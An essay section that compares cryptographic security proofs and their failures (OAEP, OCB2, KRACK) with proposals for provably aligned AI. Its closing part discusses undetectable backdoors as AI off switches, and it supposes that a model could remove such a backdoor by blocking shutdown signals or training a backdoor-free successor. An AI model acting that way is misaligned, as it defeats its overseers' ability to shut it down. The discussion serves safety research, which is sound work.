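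## The comparison with cryptographic schemes proved secure

Cryptographers also prove theorems about definitions that might be wrong, and have done so since the early 1980s. Many people try to break what they build, so their mistakes tend to be found eventually. Some researchers hope that a theory of agency could one day support claims about AI systems the way cryptographic proofs support claims about ciphers. How reasonable that hope is depends on how well those proofs have held up and how similar the two subjects are.

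### How a security proof works

A security proof has three parts. A game specifies what an attacker may do and what counts as winning. A hardness assumption states that no efficient program can solve a certain problem. A reduction turns any program that wins the game into one that solves the problem, so if the assumption is true, no efficient program can win.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a short random key $k$, and a public program $G$ stretches the key into a long string of bits. To encrypt a message $m$, Alice compares it with $G(k)$ bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ:

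$$c=m\oplus G(k)$$

If the message is 1011 and $G(k)$ is 0110, she sends 1101. Bob repeats the operation with the same string and gets 1011 back.

In the game, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. Alice tosses a coin to decide which to encrypt, and the attacker sees the ciphertext and guesses which message it encrypts. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half. The assumption is that no efficient program can distinguish the output of $G$ from a sequence of coin tosses of the same length.

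Now suppose an attacker wins 60% of the time. We can use it to build a tester, which receives a string $y$ and must decide whether it came from $G$ or from coin tosses. The tester gets two messages from the attacker, picks one at random, $m$, and returns $y\oplus m$ as the ciphertext. If the attacker guesses correctly, the tester outputs "$G$"; otherwise it outputs "coins".

If $y$ came from $G$, the attacker is playing the real game, so the tester answers "$G$" 60% of the time. If $y$ came from coin tosses, the ciphertext is completely random whichever message was encrypted, so the attacker is right, and the tester answers "$G$", exactly half the time. The tester's answers therefore depend on where $y$ came from, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument turns any advantage against the cipher into an equal advantage against $G$.

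This proof is correct, but the cipher is easy to misuse. The attacker in the game sees only one ciphertext. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, anyone who sees both ciphertexts can combine them so that $G(k)$ cancels, and what remains often reveals both messages. The attacker in the game also can't alter the ciphertext, whereas someone who alters it on its way to Bob can change the message without knowing the key. Neither attack contradicts the theorem, which covers only the attacks the game allows.

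Cryptographers deal with this by giving the attacker more power. In the most demanding standard game for public-key encryption, the attacker may request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it has to guess about, both before and after receiving that one. Real attackers have broken a widely used encryption standard with much less help, using only a server that revealed whether a ciphertext was valid.

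### OAEP: a missing link for seven years

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced OAEP, a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. It uses a function $f$ that anyone can compute but only the holder of a private key can reverse. To encrypt a message $x$, the sender picks a random string $r$ and computes

$$s=G(r)\oplus(x\,\|\,0\ldots0),\qquad t=H(s)\oplus r,\qquad y=f(s,t).$$

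Here $\|$ means "followed by", and $G$ and $H$ are public hash functions, which scramble their inputs. The proof treats each as an enormous table of random entries that anyone can look up. The receiver reverses the steps and rejects the ciphertext unless the zeros reappear.

The reduction is difficult because the attacker needs answers to its decryption requests, but the solver running the attacker has no private key. In Bellare and Rogaway's solution, the solver records which table entries the attacker looks up. If the attacker makes up a ciphertext without looking up the right entries, the zeros will almost certainly be missing, so the solver can safely reject it. If the attacker did look them up, the solver can work out the message from the record.

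Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out that this argument overlooks the target ciphertext. The target also depends on table entries, but the person who encrypted it looked those up, not the attacker. If the attacker can turn the target into a new valid ciphertext, the solver may lack the record it needs to decrypt the new one. The 1994 argument therefore covers only attackers who make no more decryption requests after receiving the target.

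The gap was easy to miss partly because two properties shared a name. In 1994, Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP has a property they called plaintext awareness. In 1998, they and two colleagues gave the same name to a stronger property and proved that it implies security in the most demanding game. Both proofs are valid, so checking each one separately would not have revealed that nobody had proved OAEP has the stronger property.

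Shoup also showed that the usual kind of reduction, which uses the attacker and $f$ only through their inputs and outputs, can't fill the gap. He described a hypothetical setting in which $f$ is hard to reverse but OAEP is insecure. A correct reduction of this kind would also have to work in that setting, so there can't be one.

RSA–OAEP, the version people were using, was still secure. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, proved that OAEP is secure if it is hard to recover even $s$, the first part of $f$'s input. In general, this is a stronger assumption than that the whole input is hard to recover, but for RSA the two are equally hard. Shoup had already proved security for one special case of RSA, and described the security of the RSA version as arising "essentially by accident, rather than by design". The case resembles Lorell's result on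 natural latents, where a conclusion turned out to be true although its first proof had failed.

Even the repaired theorem promises less than it seems to. If $q_G$ and $q_H$ are the numbers of entries the attacker looks up in each table, $t$ is its running time and $T_f$ is the time needed to compute $f$ once, the solver's running time can be as long as roughly

$$t+q_G\,q_H\,T_f.$$

Suppose an attacker makes $2^{60}$ look-ups in each table. The solver may then need $2^{120}$ computations of $f$. By the usual estimates, factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key directly would take about $2^{80}$ steps, so a solver that takes a trillion times as long contradicts nothing, and the theorem doesn't rule out this attacker at that key size. Boldyreva (2009) made the same complaint in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, that the guaranteed security isn't very high for practical choices of key. The scheme isn't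 necessarily weak, but people's confidence in it comes partly from experience.

About fifteen years after OAEP appeared, *Beyond Provable Security* presented a machine-checked proof under the same assumption as the repair. It also corrected minor glitches that remained in the published proofs, even though experts had by then examined OAEP more closely than almost any other scheme.

### OCB2: a theorem used outside its conditions

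A block cipher encrypts a short block of data, usually 128 bits. Protecting a longer message requires a procedure that applies the cipher to many blocks and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect forgeries. In 2004 Rogaway published such a procedure, OCB2, with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009.

In October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another that the receiver will accept. They confirmed this by running the attack on reference code for the scheme. OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only under certain restrictions on its use, which OCB2 sometimes violates. The theorem about the component was true, but the security proof for OCB2 applied it to a case its premises exclude.

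Inoue and Minematsu noticed a small flaw in the proof while rereading it for educational purposes and looking for improvements. They firmly believed the design was secure, so they first tried several times to repair the proof. Gillen and Harwood discovered in much the same way that the resampling theorem was false.

Inoue and Minematsu had found no way to read secret messages, but two weeks later another researcher announced a way to break secrecy as well, and three days after that a third announced a way to recover the full message. OCB2 had been public for 14 years. A change made for OCB2, the second version of the scheme, introduced the fault, and the earlier and later versions are not vulnerable to these attacks.

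### KRACK: a true theorem about too small a model

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers published a proof that this exchange is secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described KRACK, a family of attacks that make a device reinstall a key it is already using. Reinstalling the key resets a counter meant to make each packet's encryption different. The device may then encrypt two packets with the same string of bits, as happens when the toy cipher is used twice with one key.

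The attackers never learn the key, so the attacks don't contradict the 2005 theorem. The theorem's model described how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device should install it for use or what happens if the device installs it twice. Software updates fixed the problem by preventing the second installation, and in 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a security proof for a more detailed model that includes installation.

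A proof assistant would have helped with OAEP and OCB2. Nobody could have completed a formal proof for OAEP without supplying the missing link. For OCB2, the author would have had to prove that the scheme respects the component's restrictions, and would have found that it doesn't. But the 2005 Wi-Fi proof would have passed a machine check, and people might then have trusted the result even more.

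### The argument over provable security

In 2004, Bellare and Rogaway wrote that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable". They recommended writing each game as a short program, changing it in small steps, and bounding how much each step can change the attacker's chance of winning. The toy cipher needs only one step, which replaces $G(k)$ with coin tosses. If a longer proof has 20 steps and each changes the attacker's chance by at most one in a billion, the total change is at most 20 in a billion. A reader can check each step by comparing two nearly identical programs.

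Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made a broader attack the same year in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They thought the phrase was misleading, because a loose reduction may guarantee nothing at practical key sizes and a definition may leave out important attacks. OAEP was one of their examples. They also argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography. Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that it felt ridiculous even to answer such a claim, and that they had misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography does.

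Koblitz and Menezes were right about the phrase, and OCB2 and KRACK are later examples that support them. But their evidence doesn't show that cryptographers would do better with fewer proofs. Inoue and Minematsu found the fault in OCB2 by reading its proof, and the bad step led them to the weakness in the scheme. If Rogaway had offered only his expert opinion that OCB2 was secure, they would have had nothing so specific to check. A written definition of what an attacker may do also helps critics, because they can then name something it leaves out.

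Programs that check cryptographic proofs have made the step-by-step method more reliable. One such program, EasyCrypt, combines automatic theorem provers with interactive proof assistants. Researchers first used it to check existing schemes. *Verified Security of Redundancy-Free Encryption from Rabin and RSA* (Barthe, Pointcheval and Zanella-Béguelin, 2012) then used it on a new scheme, so the scheme's first published proof was already machine-checked. People still did most of the work of finding proofs. *Fully Automated Analysis of Padding-Based Encryption in the Computational Model* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) noted that EasyCrypt and a similar tool, CryptoVerif, couldn't find proofs automatically for many interesting schemes.

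Firefox and Chrome now include cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs, but such proofs usually cover only part of a library. In November 2025, a developer reported that libcrux, a library with verified components, could produce wrong results on some processors. The fault was in a small piece of code connecting the library to the processor's instructions, and the proofs assumed that code was correct. In early 2026, Nadim Kobeissi reported more faults in libcrux and a related library, including missing checks on inputs, and argued that the label "formally verified" had given users false assurance. As with KRACK, the proofs covered less than people assumed.

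### What advocates of the analogy claim

Kosoy drew the comparison with cryptography in an interview with Will Petillo. She hopes a mathematical theory of agents will produce a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, meaning one that pursues what people value. Researchers could then look for algorithms that provably meet the definition. If they can't find proofs, they might at least have conjectures that certain algorithms are safe, which she compared to conjectures in cryptography that "have very strong evidential support". *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* calls this approach "desiderata-first" because it starts from the properties a safe system should have before looking for algorithms.

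Kosoy argues that people now debate the safety of AI designs with vague philosophical arguments, and that even a well-supported conjecture would be an improvement. She also thinks that trial and error can't be the final method, because nobody gets another try after a failure that kills everyone. OCB2 and KRACK don't refute her, because she doesn't say that cryptographic proofs make real systems unbreakable.

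Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of very capable AI. Even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and a simple program can check a proof however hard it was to find. They therefore propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a safety specification. An untrustworthy AI could write both the program and the proof, because the proof can be checked without trusting the AI.

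This advantage would hold even against systems far more capable than their makers. But Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to people, with help from AI. As an easy case, they suggest specifying that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Elsewhere, they recount that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A launch system with that code could satisfy their specification, because anyone who typed eight zeros would have valid credentials.

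### Definitions of success

Cryptographers broadly agree on the demanding game for public-key encryption. Shoup gives two reasons to think it is the right one for general use. A cipher that meets it suits a wide range of applications, and designers can usually prove a larger system secure when it uses such a cipher as a component. The definition also turned out to be equivalent to one that starts from a different idea, that nobody can turn one ciphertext into a different one with a related message. The same kind of agreement between independent definitions supports the definition of computability.

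Theories of agency have few counterparts to cryptography's equivalent definitions and composition theorems. The different senses in which AIXI is "best" are not equivalent, and agents that ruin themselves satisfy some of them. Researchers also have few theorems about building larger agents out of parts that meet a definition. The requirement that any agents a corrigible agent builds also be corrigible comes closest, and utility indifference does not meet it.

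Logical induction is the closest in form to a cryptographic scheme, with the traders as attackers who win by exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't need a hardness assumption, because their algorithm does far more computation than any single trader it has to resist. In cryptography, the users do very little computation, and the attacker may do an enormous amount. This is why a phone can run a cipher with a security proof, while the logical induction algorithm is far too slow to be practical.

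The two also differ in what they guarantee at a particular time. Like the logical induction criterion, basic cryptographic definitions concern the long run, as keys get longer, but Fujisaki and colleagues' theorem gives a figure for any given number of look-ups. Shoup could use such figures to show that a guarantee was meaningless for 1,024-bit keys. Nobody can make a similar check on the criterion, because it doesn't specify how good a market's prices must be next year.

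### Shared assumptions

The assumption that large numbers are hard to factor has strong support because many people have tried and failed to refute it. In 1977, the inventors of RSA published a challenge that required factoring a 129-digit number, and nobody succeeded until 1994. By 2020, the record for numbers of this kind was 250 digits, while common RSA keys have more than 600. Every failed attempt adds some support to all the schemes that depend on factoring.

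The assumption could still fail. Yael Kalai, a cryptographer quoted by MIT CSAIL, said that if an attacker has a quantum computer, "most of cryptography goes away". But because cryptographers list their assumptions explicitly, they know which ones a quantum computer would break, and they have been replacing the schemes that depend on them.

The premises of theorems about agents rarely work this way. Complete preferences, an environment without traps, and copies that can recognise one another are conditions that hold for some agents and worlds but not others. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't refute a conjecture, and failing to find one wouldn't make the next agent's preferences any more likely to be complete, so someone has to check the premise for each system.

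Kosoy's remarks on deep learning suggest a better candidate. Theorems show that some problems are infeasible for any learning algorithm, even when a neural network could represent the right answer exactly. Yet neural networks succeed on many kinds of real problems, so she infers that the world must have some general property that makes it learnable. Nobody has yet stated this property. If someone did, everyone who trains a neural network would be testing it, and a theorem about agents could then rely on an assumption with as much support as the hardness of factoring.

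### Targets and feedback

An attacker needs a precisely defined target. OCB2 had a full specification and reference code, so Inoue and Minematsu could demonstrate a forgery to anyone who doubted their reasoning. AIXI has an exact definition, but nobody can run it, and functional decision theory is too vague to attack in this way. PrudentBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, is an exception, because it has exact rules and anyone who thinks they can exploit it can submit an opponent.

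In the cases above, errors in cryptography weren't always found sooner than errors in agent theory. The gap in OAEP's proof lasted about seven years, and the faults in OCB2 and the Wi-Fi handshake lasted more than a decade, while the false resampling theorem about natural latents lasted two months. Refuting a false inequality about probability distributions is as easy as breaking a bad cipher, and often easier.

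Cryptography has an advantage once someone suspects a fault. The attacks on OCB2 went from forgery to full recovery of messages in under three weeks. News of the OAEP problem also reached the people who needed it. By June 2001, before the conference at which the papers appeared, Joseph Ashwood was describing both the gap and the repair on a mailing list for web standards. People could then take practical steps, such as installing an update or withdrawing a standard. If a definition of good agency is wrong, there may be no demonstration that settles the matter, as the long disagreement about Bomb illustrates. And if people discovered the mistake only after a very capable system had acted on it, an update might come too late.

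Cryptographers could also have predicted many of their failures. Someone who reads a security model carefully can usually list attacks that it leaves out, such as measuring how long a device takes to respond, but the people who deploy a scheme often don't think the list is important enough to act on. This suggests that it would be useful to publish, alongside each theorem about agency, the situations its model excludes. The method works less well for agents, because a capable agent may find options that nobody thought to list.

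The attacker also differs between the two fields. Alice and Bob trust their own devices and worry about someone else, whereas many people who study AI safety worry about the system they are building. A hardness assumption would still help, because it limits every efficient program, including a very intelligent one. But it limits only what the program can compute, so an agent that can't break a cipher may still persuade someone to give it the key.

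### Can anyone define what people value?

The most common objection to the analogy is that human values are not as simple as secrecy. Aaronson raises it in *Theory and AI Alignment* when he discusses how a weak but honest judge might force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Theorems in complexity theory show that this is possible for statements already written in mathematical form. But Aaronson asks how anyone could write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" in that form, and suggests that doing so may be 90% of the problem.

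Kosoy agrees that human values are complicated. They include love, friendship and beauty, and she attributes them to accidents of evolution on one planet. Her proposal doesn't require anyone to list them. She wants to define a person as a computation that the universe is running, and have the AI work out its user's values from the user's computation, which includes thoughts that never show up in behaviour.

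Cryptography offers some support for this strategy. In the game for the toy cipher, the attacker chooses any two messages, so the proof covers every secret Alice might have without listing them. Similarly, a definition of an aligned agent might cover every possible set of values without describing any of them.

A message is already a string of bits before the encryption game begins, but a person's values aren't written down anywhere. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning and tells his doctor every month that he wants to quit. A formal definition has to determine whether helping him means fetching the cigarettes or hiding them. Different rules for inferring his values will give different answers, and he may not agree with any of them. Kosoy treats people as learners who make mistakes, which is more realistic than treating them as perfect agents, but someone still has to judge which of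 the man's choices are mistakes, and the encryption game requires no such judgement.

A narrower goal, such as requiring a machine to shut down when someone presses a button, would avoid some of the problem because it doesn't require a definition of beauty. But Soares and colleagues found that even this goal was hard to define well, so the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle.

### Cryptographic definitions for AI systems

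Some researchers are already trying to write cryptographic definitions for AI systems, usually for one property at a time. A basic definition covers images altered to fool a classifier. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the usual version, in which an altered image is an adversarial example if it changes the classifier's answer and is within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. One common distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

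The notes point out that stickers on a stop sign or a change in the lighting can easily exceed any reasonable limit while leaving the meaning of the image alone. A calculation shows how badly the definition can go wrong. Take a photograph of a speed limit sign with a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be 50. Darkening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of

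$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times0.1^2}=100,$$

so the definition ignores a classifier that fails at dusk. Repainting the sign from 30 to 80 might completely change 400 pixels, which is a distance of only 20. A classifier that correctly reads the new number has changed its answer, so it counts as fooled. The definition was supposed to capture changes that don't affect what an image means, and nobody has a formula for that.

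A backdoor is a hidden instruction that changes how a model behaves. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can put a backdoor into certain kinds of model so that nobody can detect it efficiently. Aaronson suggests that developers might use one as an emergency off switch that even the model couldn't find. He adds that other researchers have since pointed out technical issues with the 2022 paper, and that more work is needed.

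He also notes that a backdoor can be undetectable and still be removable. A model could surround itself with a program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown, or train a successor that lacks the backdoor. A developer would want a backdoor that the model can remove only by giving up abilities that are useful to it, and Aaronson presents how to define such a backdoor as an open problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, likewise lists better formal notions of defence against backdoors among the problems it wants researchers to work on.

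Paul Christiano poses one of the more precise questions, about a neural network with $2n$ input bits and $n$ outputs, where a disaster happens when every output is negative. If the weights are random, each input has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of causing a disaster, so about $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ inputs will do so. For $n=20$, this is about a million inputs out of a trillion. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a random network to have no disastrous inputs. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has no disastrous inputs, there is a short piece of evidence that lets someone check, with 99% confidence, that the network isn't random.

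Aaronson doubts it, because he thinks a network might have the property for reasons nobody could ever understand. But the two agree on what the conjecture means, and a proof or a refutation would settle it. The question still needed adjusting before anyone could ask it about random neural networks. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar found that, with some common designs, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, which makes the two cases either trivial or impossible to tell apart. They worked out which designs avoid this for networks that are very wide compared with their depth.

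Cryptography has been most productive here in proving what can't be done. In a seminar called *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Greg Gluch presented a result that filters for harmful content can't achieve alignment on their own if they treat the model as a black box. He also presented a result that every learning task has at least one of a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that works on many models. To prove that a method doesn't work, a definition of failure only has to cover some bad cases, since one unavoidable failure is enough, whereas a proof that an AI system is safe needs a definition that covers all of them.
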